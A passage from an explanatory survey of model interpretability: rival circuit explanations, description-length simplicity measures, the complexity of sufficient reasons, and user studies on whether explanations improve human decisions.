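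The people who wrote those descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, asking a language model for its best guesses takes a minute, and an investigator who does this before reading any activations will know what the tool added beyond those guesses.

Another model may be able to explain a model's behaviour as well as the model itself can. After training on the results of CHIVE experiments, Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model predicted the effects of edits on their own behaviour about as well as Opus did from the transcript. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each other's results, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The training apparently taught them how a particular model tends to behave, without giving them special access to their own workings.

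### True of the model, false of the world

Scientists often explain a network trained on data about a disease or the climate because they hope to learn about the disease or the climate itself. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that drawing conclusions about the world from an explanation of the model needs separate evidence, even when the model is accurate and the explanation is faithful. Accuracy is how well the model's outputs match what happened, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model, so neither establishes that the model works the way the world does.

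In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the maps correctly showed that the networks used the markers. But the markers have nothing to do with the disease. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which marked their X-rays differently. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

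Testing at more hospitals does not always reveal such a shortcut. Suppose sick patients everywhere lie differently from healthy ones for X-rays. A network that relies on posture would then be accurate at every hospital, and its test results would match those of a network that relies on the lungs. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would need X-rays of sick patients in a healthy patient's posture. They could create these by editing images, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way, but they would have to suspect posture first.

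A faithful explanation of a model may not show what causes the outcome it predicts, even if the model is right about every possible case. The loan network and the engineer's rewritten version give every applicant the same score through different hidden layers. Even if those scores were always correct, a faithful description of either layer would not show which of them, if either, resembles the way people fall behind on their payments. Researchers can build known causes into a model's structure, but they then supply that knowledge themselves rather than learning it from the explanation.

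*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes a more favourable view, arguing that an approximate explanation can give real insight if its users check it and know where it is wrong, just as science has always relied on simplified models that are false in some respects. Oh and Jin would accept much of this, since they object only to treating an explanation as proof. They allow that an explanation can suggest how something might work if existing theory or other evidence supports the suggestion or researchers can test it.

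The 2024 paper also points out that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world. Replacing a black box with a scorecard therefore removes only the gap between the explanation and the model. If a lender's scorecard awards points for savings, applicants can see that saving more would improve their score. This doesn't show that saving more would make them more likely to repay, because people who save may differ from others in many ways. To test that, the lender could help a randomly chosen group of borrowers to save and compare their repayments with those of other borrowers.

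## Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

More than one explanation can pass every test that researchers devise. Researchers have found examples by checking every candidate explanation in networks small enough to allow it.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They looked for explanations in two ways:

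- Starting from the network, they listed every circuit, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They deleted everything outside the circuit and kept it if it still computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or".
- Starting from a formula for XOR, they looked for neurons that carried its intermediate steps. A match was perfect if copying those neurons' activations from one run into another always changed the output as the formula predicted.

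Researchers found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each. For just two formulas, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

The number of explanations rose quickly with the size of the network. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median network had 38 explanations by the circuit method and 8 by the formula method. With five neurons per layer, it had 910,000 by the circuit method and 3,700 by the formula method. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, at least up to four gates, probably because they had less spare capacity.

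These counts overstate the problem, because some of the rival explanations hardly differ. In one example from the paper, neuron P is on unless both inputs are 1, and neuron Q is on only if both are 0. A neuron in the next layer is on whenever P is on, and it can validly be labeled either "P or Q" or "P". Since Q is never on without P, the two labels give the same result on every input and would differ only if someone switched Q on by itself. Two of the matched formulas also use the same neurons and differ only in whether a high value counts as 1 or 0. But other matches place the same step in different neurons, which matters to anyone deciding which neuron to edit.

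### Rivals in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but simple arithmetic suggests that different circuits can explain the same answer equally well in these models too. Suppose four components add 5, 4, 2 and 1 points to an answer's score, and the model gives that answer if the score is at least 6. The model still gives the answer with only the components worth 5 and 1, or only those worth 4 and 2, and these two circuits share no components. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves more generally that some circuits with little overlap must produce nearly the same scores, because the number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size. Such circuits also give the same answer, unless the model was close to giving a different one.

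Experiments on trained language models give similar results. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

The choice between circuits that fit equally well matters little if they carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, in which a model given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C has to continue with D. They varied how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least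 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The differences seem to have come from the extraction method, which selects among connections that can do the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running the extraction several times and keeping the connections that most runs select.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the analyst's settings instead of the inputs. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published tools, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. He then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into the kind of statement that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections, and 73.2 percent of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement located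 the behaviour in many components of the early layers, and the next most common in a few components of the late layers. The behaviour of these circuits matched hardly more often than it would by chance, so they were not interchangeable either.

However, each of Mahale's circuits had to pass only one of four measures, so they did not all fit equally well by the same standard. One measure accepted nearly every circuit, while another rejected 78 percent. Using a single measure reduced the disagreement to 59.4 percent. When Mahale instead compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statements, 27.1 percent of pairs still placed the behaviour in different layers, compared with 38.2 percent for random circuits. An agreed procedure could therefore remove much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it for this model and task.

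### More tests, or more than one explanation

Sometimes two explanations fit equally well only because nobody has run the test that would distinguish them. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues describe a network in which neurons A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The table compares this network with three candidate circuits.

| Test | Network | A alone | B alone | A and B |
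|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfect on ordinary inputs. A researcher who preferred the smallest would discard the only correct one and still have no reason to choose A over B. The interventions in the last two rows show which circuit is correct.

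If one candidate explanation is exactly right, extra tests can only narrow the list of explanations that still fit. In this example we know which interventions to try, but in a large network, backups may operate on only some inputs, and finding the tests that expose them is an open problem. Some interventions also put the network into states it never reaches in use, which makes the results hard to interpret.

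The other reply is to accept several explanations. The 2025 paper compares them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion in terms of different quantities but make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations is reasonable if they agree about whatever the user plans to do. A developer who only wants to predict the output of the A-and-B network on ordinary inputs can use any of the three circuits, but deleting A won't switch the behaviour off, because B still works. A company that files one of Mahale's statements will mislead the regulator if it knows that equally defensible settings support the opposite statement. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the surviving explanations instead of an arbitrary one, which seems most important when they would lead readers to act differently.

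Developers who train their own models can also rule out some competing explanations in advance. Madsen and colleagues built a concept layer into Steerling-8B's computation, so nobody has to choose between different ways of splitting that layer's representations into concepts.

### Equally accurate models with conflicting explanations

So far the model has stayed fixed while the explanations varied. A lender also has to choose a model, and several equally accurate ones may give different reasons for the same decision. Suppose again that every past applicant had as many children as missed payments. Two models then fit the records equally well:

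- Model 1: risk = 2 × missed payments − savings
- Model 2: risk = 2 × children − savings

An applicant with three missed payments, three children and two months of savings scores 4 under both models. A faithful explanation attributes that score to the missed payments in model 1 and to the children in model 2. Both formulas use two inputs, so we can't choose between them on simplicity. The models would give different scores to an applicant with three missed payments, no children and the same savings (4 under model 1 and −2 under model 2), but the lender has never seen such an applicant.

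Real models rarely match this exactly, but most model pairs in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* showed a milder form of the same conflict in their SHAP rankings. A lender should expect such conflicts whenever the Rashomon set is large.

If the applicant asks why this lender turned them down, the answer has to come from the model that made the decision. If they ask what makes people fail to repay, an explanation of one model is weak evidence. The lender could fit several models of similar accuracy and check whether they all rely on missed payments. Even if they do, they may all be wrong in the same way, so records of applicants for whom the two inputs differ would be better evidence. Until it has those records, the lender can also choose between models on other grounds, such as a policy against penalising parents.

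### Measuring simplicity in bits

A preference for the simpler explanation needs a measure of simplicity. Description length, which also helps to compare probes, counts the bits it takes to send someone the data. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply it to sparse autoencoders. The sender transmits the dictionary of features once and then, for each activation, lists the active features and their strengths. If $k$ of the $D$ features are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, one activation costs at most about

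$$k\,(B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits},$$

because it takes $\log_2 D$ bits to pick out one feature from $D$.

Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct the same activations with equal error. Each activation vector has 1,000 numbers, and each number takes 8 bits. The smaller dictionary has 1,024 features, with 8 active at a time, and the larger has 16,384, with 4 active at a time.

| | 1,024 features | 16,384 features |
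|---|---|---|
| Bits per activation | 8 × (8 + 10) = 144 | 4 × (8 + 14) = 88 |
| Bits for the dictionary | 8.192 million | 131.072 million |
| Total for 1 million activations | 152 million | 219 million |
| Total for 10 million activations | 1,448 million | 1,011 million |

The larger dictionary saves 56 bits per activation but takes 122.88 million more bits to store, so its total description is shorter only after about 2.2 million activations. A rule that counted only active features would favor the larger dictionary from the start.

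Researchers train these dictionaries on hundreds of millions of activations, so the space needed to store the dictionary hardly matters to them, and Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out of their numerical examples. It matters more to an auditor with a hundred transcripts of 2,000 tokens each, which yield only 200,000 activations. For that many activations, the smaller dictionary is the better choice.

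Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to a published dictionary for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 of them active at a time. At 7 bits per number, describing an activation takes 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending its 768 numbers directly. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one entry would be active, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies by the 7 bits where its formula adds them.) The comparison is slightly biased towards the published dictionary, because that dictionary explains 93 percent of the variance while the other two codes lose nothing.

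They also trained dictionaries of different sizes on pictures of handwritten digits and compared the dictionaries that had the same error. The widest dictionaries learned features that resembled whole digits, and the narrowest learned small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could belong to several digits. The result is encouraging, but it comes from simple pictures whose parts anyone can recognise.

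Description length can also prevent needless features. Suppose concepts A and B each appear in 10 percent of activations, independently of each other, so that both appear in 1 percent. A dictionary could have one feature for each concept, or three features for "only A", "only B" and "both". Ignoring the strengths, the cost of sending whether a feature with frequency $p$ is active is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}.$$

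With two features, an average of 0.20 are active and each activation takes 0.94 bits to describe. With three features, an average of only 0.19 are active, so choosing the sparser explanation would select three, but each activation takes 0.95 bits. Choosing the shorter description correctly selects two. If both concepts instead appear together in 8 percent of activations, describing each activation with three features takes only 0.69 bits, so the three-feature explanation is both sparser and shorter.

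### The fewest facts that fix a decision

People affected by a decision may want the shortest list of facts that was enough to produce it. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that fixes the output, whatever the other facts are. Suppose a lender gives 4 points for savings, 3 for a steady job and 2 for a clean payment record, and approves anyone with at least 6. For an applicant with all three, savings and the job are a sufficient reason because they add up to 7, and savings and the clean record are another because they add up to 6. No single fact is enough, so these two pairs tie as the shortest explanation.

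A reason can also be free of unnecessary facts without being the shortest. If the lender approves anyone who has savings, and anyone who has both a job and a clean record, then "job and clean record" is a minimal sufficient reason, because neither fact is enough without the other. But "savings" is a shorter reason. Computer scientists call the shortest sufficient reason a minimum one.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved how hard several tasks are for models with yes-or-no inputs, including finding a minimum reason. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, there is a fast way to check a proposed solution but no known fast way to find one. For a coNP-complete problem, the same is true of proofs that the answer is no.

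| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a minimum sufficient reason | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a proposed reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest change that flips the output | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |

Finding a short list of facts that guarantees the decision is easy for a linear model. One can rank the facts by how many points they contribute to the decision, keep the top few and check that the decision holds even if the rest are as unfavourable as possible. In the example, this gives "savings and job". Ranking facts one at a time does not work for a decision tree, because a fact may matter only in combination with others. The problem is harder still for neural networks, where it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. It combines two searches, one for a short list of facts and another for some setting of the remaining inputs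 that would overturn the decision.

Finding the shortest reason is hard even for decision trees, which are a standard example of a readable model. But trees are easier than linear models when the task is to count how many ways of filling in the unknown inputs would lead to approval. Barceló and colleagues therefore find neither model easier to interpret overall, and they do not claim that their measure captures what people find understandable. Their results also describe worst cases and rest on standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP. A scorecard with eight inputs has only 256 combinations of facts, so a computer can try them all, even if the search is hard for large models.

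One can find a minimal reason without searching every combination of facts. The method starts with all the facts, tries to drop each in turn, and leaves it out if the remaining facts are still sufficient. This takes one check per fact, but the result can depend on the order in which the facts are tried. In the savings-or-job example, trying to drop savings first leads to the two-fact reason.

Each check is hard to compute for a neural network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed it up by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network's output ranges are guaranteed to contain the original's outputs, so a reason that is sufficient for the smaller network is provably sufficient for the original. If a check fails, they repeat it on a slightly larger network. Faster methods without such proofs usually returned reasons that were not sufficient.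 The proofs cover only inputs within a chosen distance of the one being explained, so a user should report that distance with the reason.

A rejected applicant may prefer a contrastive reason, a set of inputs whose change could alter the decision. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) considers the case in which the alternatives come from a dataset. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm finds even a minimal contrastive reason (one from which no input can be dropped) for every neural network or ensemble of trees. Settling for a minimal reason instead of a minimum one (the smallest possible) therefore does not always make the search fast.

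### Is the shortest explanation the true one?

Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable, because a table of all past outputs fits perfectly and predicts nothing new. There is also a mathematical reason to trust short explanations that fit a lot of data. Only about a million descriptions are shorter than 20 bits, while a record of 40 yes-or-no answers can take about a trillion forms. The chance that any of the short descriptions fits a random record exactly is therefore less than one in a million, so someone who finds one that fits has probably found a real pattern. This argument only applies if they chose the language of the descriptions before seeing the record, since otherwise they could invent a one-word name for any record.

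The argument shows that a short explanation is unlikely to fit well by coincidence, but it doesn't show that the shortest one matches the network's mechanism. In the network with neurons A and B, the shortest explanations that fit ordinary inputs are both wrong. Training rewards a network for accurate outputs, so training won't necessarily remove a backup that makes the explanation longer.

Correlated concepts, such as missed payments and children, cause a similar problem. Description length, like the sparsity penalty, can favour a single feature that merges the two, because it measures how economically the features describe the activations, not how they affect the output.

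The result also depends on the code. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare a dictionary that has separate features for birds and for other animals with a code that uses two steps. The code first records whether an animal is present and, only if one is, whether it is a bird. This second option always takes fewer bits, although it has more active features. Two researchers who both want the shortest explanation could therefore choose different ones.

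The artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues supports both sides. In its more realistic version, the four autoencoder designs reconstructed the activations about equally well, and the formula above gives them all the same length, about 393 bits at 8 bits per number. Yet TopK recovered far more of the true features than the others, so this measure of simplicity could not have identified the best dictionary. However, TopK also had the strictest limit on active features. Insisting on simplicity can evidently help when the truth is simple, as it was here because the researchers built the data that way.

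Simplicity seems most useful for deciding which explanation to test first and for rejecting explanations that merely memorise the data. It is a poor reason to dismiss a rival explanation that has passed the same tests. Méloux and colleagues question whether one should reject a quite different explanation because it has one more node, and in their experiments sparsity could not single out one explanation. When a longer explanation correctly predicts the effect of an intervention and a shorter one does not, researchers should keep the longer one.

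### Two searches for simplicity

The simplest explanation of a model and the simplest model for a task are different things, although both involve fitting something short to data. In terms of description length, the two searches are

$$\min_{e}\,\big[\text{length}(e) + \text{length}(\text{model's outputs given } e)\big]$$

and

$$\min_{m}\,\big[\text{length}(m) + \text{length}(\text{true outcomes given } m)\big].$$

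Suppose a data error caused the lender's network to add 3 points of risk to every application submitted on a Monday. A good explanation of the network has to include this effect, because applicants and auditors need to know about the mistake, even though a model for predicting repayment would be shorter and more accurate without it. Likewise, the best logical rules in Fossemò and colleagues' work should reproduce their network's mistakes as well as its correct outputs.

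A simple model that predicts the outcome well can still be useless as an explanation of a black-box model. The three-rule list that CORELS learned may be a good replacement for COMPAS, but a defendant cannot use it to find out why COMPAS gave them a high score.

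## Checking whether the explanation helps its users

An explanation can be faithful and short and still not help its reader. An applicant may misread it, or a loan officer may find it so convincing that they stop checking the application. Finding out requires testing the explanation on people, which researchers rarely do. Only 11 percent of the explainability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed included a user study. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 11.8 percent had evaluated their explanations with a user study, yet about three quarters said explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly.

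### What to measure

A user study can measure at least four things:

- whether people can predict what the model will output
- whether they notice when an output is wrong
- whether they accept the model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong
- how confident they say they are

The first measure resembles the tests that Karvonen and colleagues gave to AI models, but with people making the predictions. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) takes three precautions. It balances cases where the model is right and wrong, since people could otherwise do well by giving the true answer. It requires a prediction for every case, so explanations that cover only a few cases get no advantage. It also tests people on edited versions of a case, so they can't answer by remembering the model's original output.

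For the third measure, researchers need separate acceptance rates for the AI's right and wrong answers. Suppose an explanation raises people's acceptance of right answers from 70 to 80 percent and of wrong answers from 50 to 60 percent. They are now more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their accuracy still rises from 68 to 76 percent if the AI is right 90 percent of the time, but it stays at 60 percent if the AI is right half the time.

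*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. When the AI gave its advice only after a person's own answer had differed from it, people were less likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

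### Visible weights and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports an early and unusually large test, with four experiments and 3,800 participants. In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had the help of a linear model, and a fifth had no model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and the screen either showed or hid its weights. All four versions made the same predictions for every apartment but one, so differences in behaviour among these four groups came almost entirely from the presentation.

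Participants practised on ten apartments and learned their true prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the weights of the two-input model were clearly the best at guessing their model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model followed theirs, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

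The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. For the other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' corrections did not differ significantly in size.

This is surprising because the visible weights reveal the flaw, and the researchers had used them to work out which apartments the model would misprice. Visible weights can apparently help someone who has time to look for mistakes, but not someone who is busy estimating prices.

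Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave much the same results as the first. In the third, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, some saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and the disadvantage of visible weights essentially disappeared. This supports the distraction theory, but the warning also told people what was unusual, and a real system would have to detect such cases by itself.

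These results come from lay people doing one task, with only a few unusual apartments. The model was simple and its workings were visible, so a developer who chooses an interpretable model still needs to test how people use it.

### How much explanations add to an AI's advice

Most of the benefit of AI advice with explanations seems to come from the advice itself. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories. People who had an AI's answers and explanations outperformed people without help by 0.52 standard deviations, and outperformed people who had only the AI's answers by 0.09. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these gains are about 5 points and 1 point.

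Even the smaller gain may be an overestimate, because it was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. Haag also found no significant difference between explanations that score the inputs, show similar examples or describe what would change the output. These are averages of varied results, so a particular explanation could still help a great deal with a particular task.

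The variation may depend partly on whether people find out if they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. They compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. When people got explanations but no feedback on outcomes, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. With feedback as well, it did 0.3 better, although the 95 percent interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

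Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants any feedback, and none compared people who got it with people who didn't, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. People plausibly need feedback to learn which explanations accompany wrong answers, but feedback doesn't guarantee that explanations will help. In the first apartment experiment, participants learned the true prices of ten practice apartments, and seeing the model's weights still did not improve their estimates.

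### Explanations that persuade

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on people who could not easily check the answer. They gave five groups of 25 high school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong, and paid them each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. The acceptance rates below follow from the paper's precision and recall figures.

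| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| An argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

One-sided arguments made people accept more right and wrong answers alike, while two-sided arguments made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support this, because people who read the full reasoning made just as many correct judgments. Each group also made about 200 judgments, so the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is about 10 points, larger than any gap in the last column.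 The two-sided format looks promising where wrong answers do serious harm, but it needs a larger test.

Some related evidence supports this. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier work in which people were more likely to question an AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted. Pointing to evidence may also help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with an AI and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent.

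People often fail to notice when an explanation is false. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that readers of long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without examining their accuracy or logic. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time rated unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as genuine ones. Asking users in a survey whether they trust an explanation therefore can't show whether they should trust it.

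### Confidence is a poor substitute

People can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer and finally its explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8 percent, but seeing the explanation did not raise it further.

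Explanations don't always raise confidence, however. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that they had no effect on it in fact-checking. On a seven-point scale, average confidence was 5.8 to 5.9 when the AI's advice was right and 5.6 to 5.8 when it was wrong, so people had little sense of when the AI had misled them.

People can also like an explanation that doesn't change their decisions. Nurse schedulers in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) welcomed explanations, but neither their confidence nor the number of recommendations they accepted changed significantly. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, so they may have been reading about the recommendation instead of checking it.

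### PatchLens

Few user studies involve methods that read activations. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adapts two such methods, the logit lens and activation patching, for people with no background in AI research. Its browser tool displays each activation as the words closest to it. A user can drag an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower onto a prompt about the Colosseum and see the model's answer change from Rome to Paris.

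Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned people to use PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a language model. The analysis covered 32 people who used PatchLens and 29 who used Transformer Explainer. Everyone then took a 13-question test on how language models produce text and rated how well they could explain the same topics.

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer | Difference (95% interval) |
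|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 | −1.22 (−2.78 to 0.34) |
| Self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 | +0.16 (−0.33 to 0.65) |

The PatchLens group scored lower and rated itself slightly higher, but the intervals for both differences include zero. The study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more, so it also doesn't show that people learn equally well with either tool. The groups differed more clearly in what they did. Twenty-one people in the PatchLens group wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with one in the other group, and PatchLens users reported less mental effort.

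Nobody took the knowledge test beforehand, and no group went without a tool, so the scores don't show how much either tool taught. One question depended on the term "weights", which the PatchLens lessons did not use. Excluding that question narrowed the gap to 0.91 questions. The test also covered general knowledge about chatbots, such as whether they look up their answers. People did not have to predict what a patch would do, which is closer to what PatchLens lets them practise.

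Lower confidence isn't necessarily a bad sign. In an earlier workshop with 13 philosophy students, those who had been the most confident at the start became less sure that they could explain how language models work. Lincroft and colleagues think these students had come to judge their knowledge more accurately.

### A minimal study

Suppose the lender wants to know whether its loan officers should see explanations of the network's risk scores. The network still has the fault that adds 3 points to every application submitted on a Monday. A small study could work like this:

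1. Choose 20 past applications whose outcomes are known. The network's recommendation should be right for 10 and wrong for 10, and the Monday fault should cause several of the mistakes.
2. Randomly divide the officers into three groups. All of them see the application and the network's recommendation. The first group sees nothing else. The second also sees a true list of what added to the score, including "submitted on a Monday: +3". The third sees a list that looks the same but credits some of the points to the applicant's postcode, which the network never uses.
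3. Ask the officers to accept or reject each recommendation and rate their confidence. Pay a bonus for correct decisions.
4. Ask them to predict the score for edited applications, such as the same one submitted on a Tuesday.
5. Ask whether they noticed anything wrong with the network, then tell the third group that its explanations were false.

| Comparison | Result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
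| True explanation and none | More right recommendations accepted, and fewer wrong ones | The explanation improves decisions |
| True explanation and none | More of both accepted | The explanation mainly persuades |
| True explanation and none | Better predictions for edited applications | Officers have learned how the network works |
| False explanation and none | More recommendations accepted | Officers are persuaded by explanations that are untrue |
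| False explanation and none | Worse predictions for edited applications | Officers believe what they read, even when it is false |
| True and false explanations | Similar decisions and predictions | The content of the explanation makes little difference |

If users' confidence rises as much with false explanations as with true ones, the lender should not use that confidence to judge the explanations. A fourth group that decides without the network would show whether the network's advice helps.

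The lender should decide in advance how large an improvement would justify showing the explanations. If officers' accuracy over 20 cases has a standard deviation of 12 points, a study needs about 90 officers per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. With 30 per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. Detecting the average gain that Haag found would take more than 1,900 people per group. A small study can identify an explanation that greatly helps or misleads people, but it will probably miss an effect of typical size.
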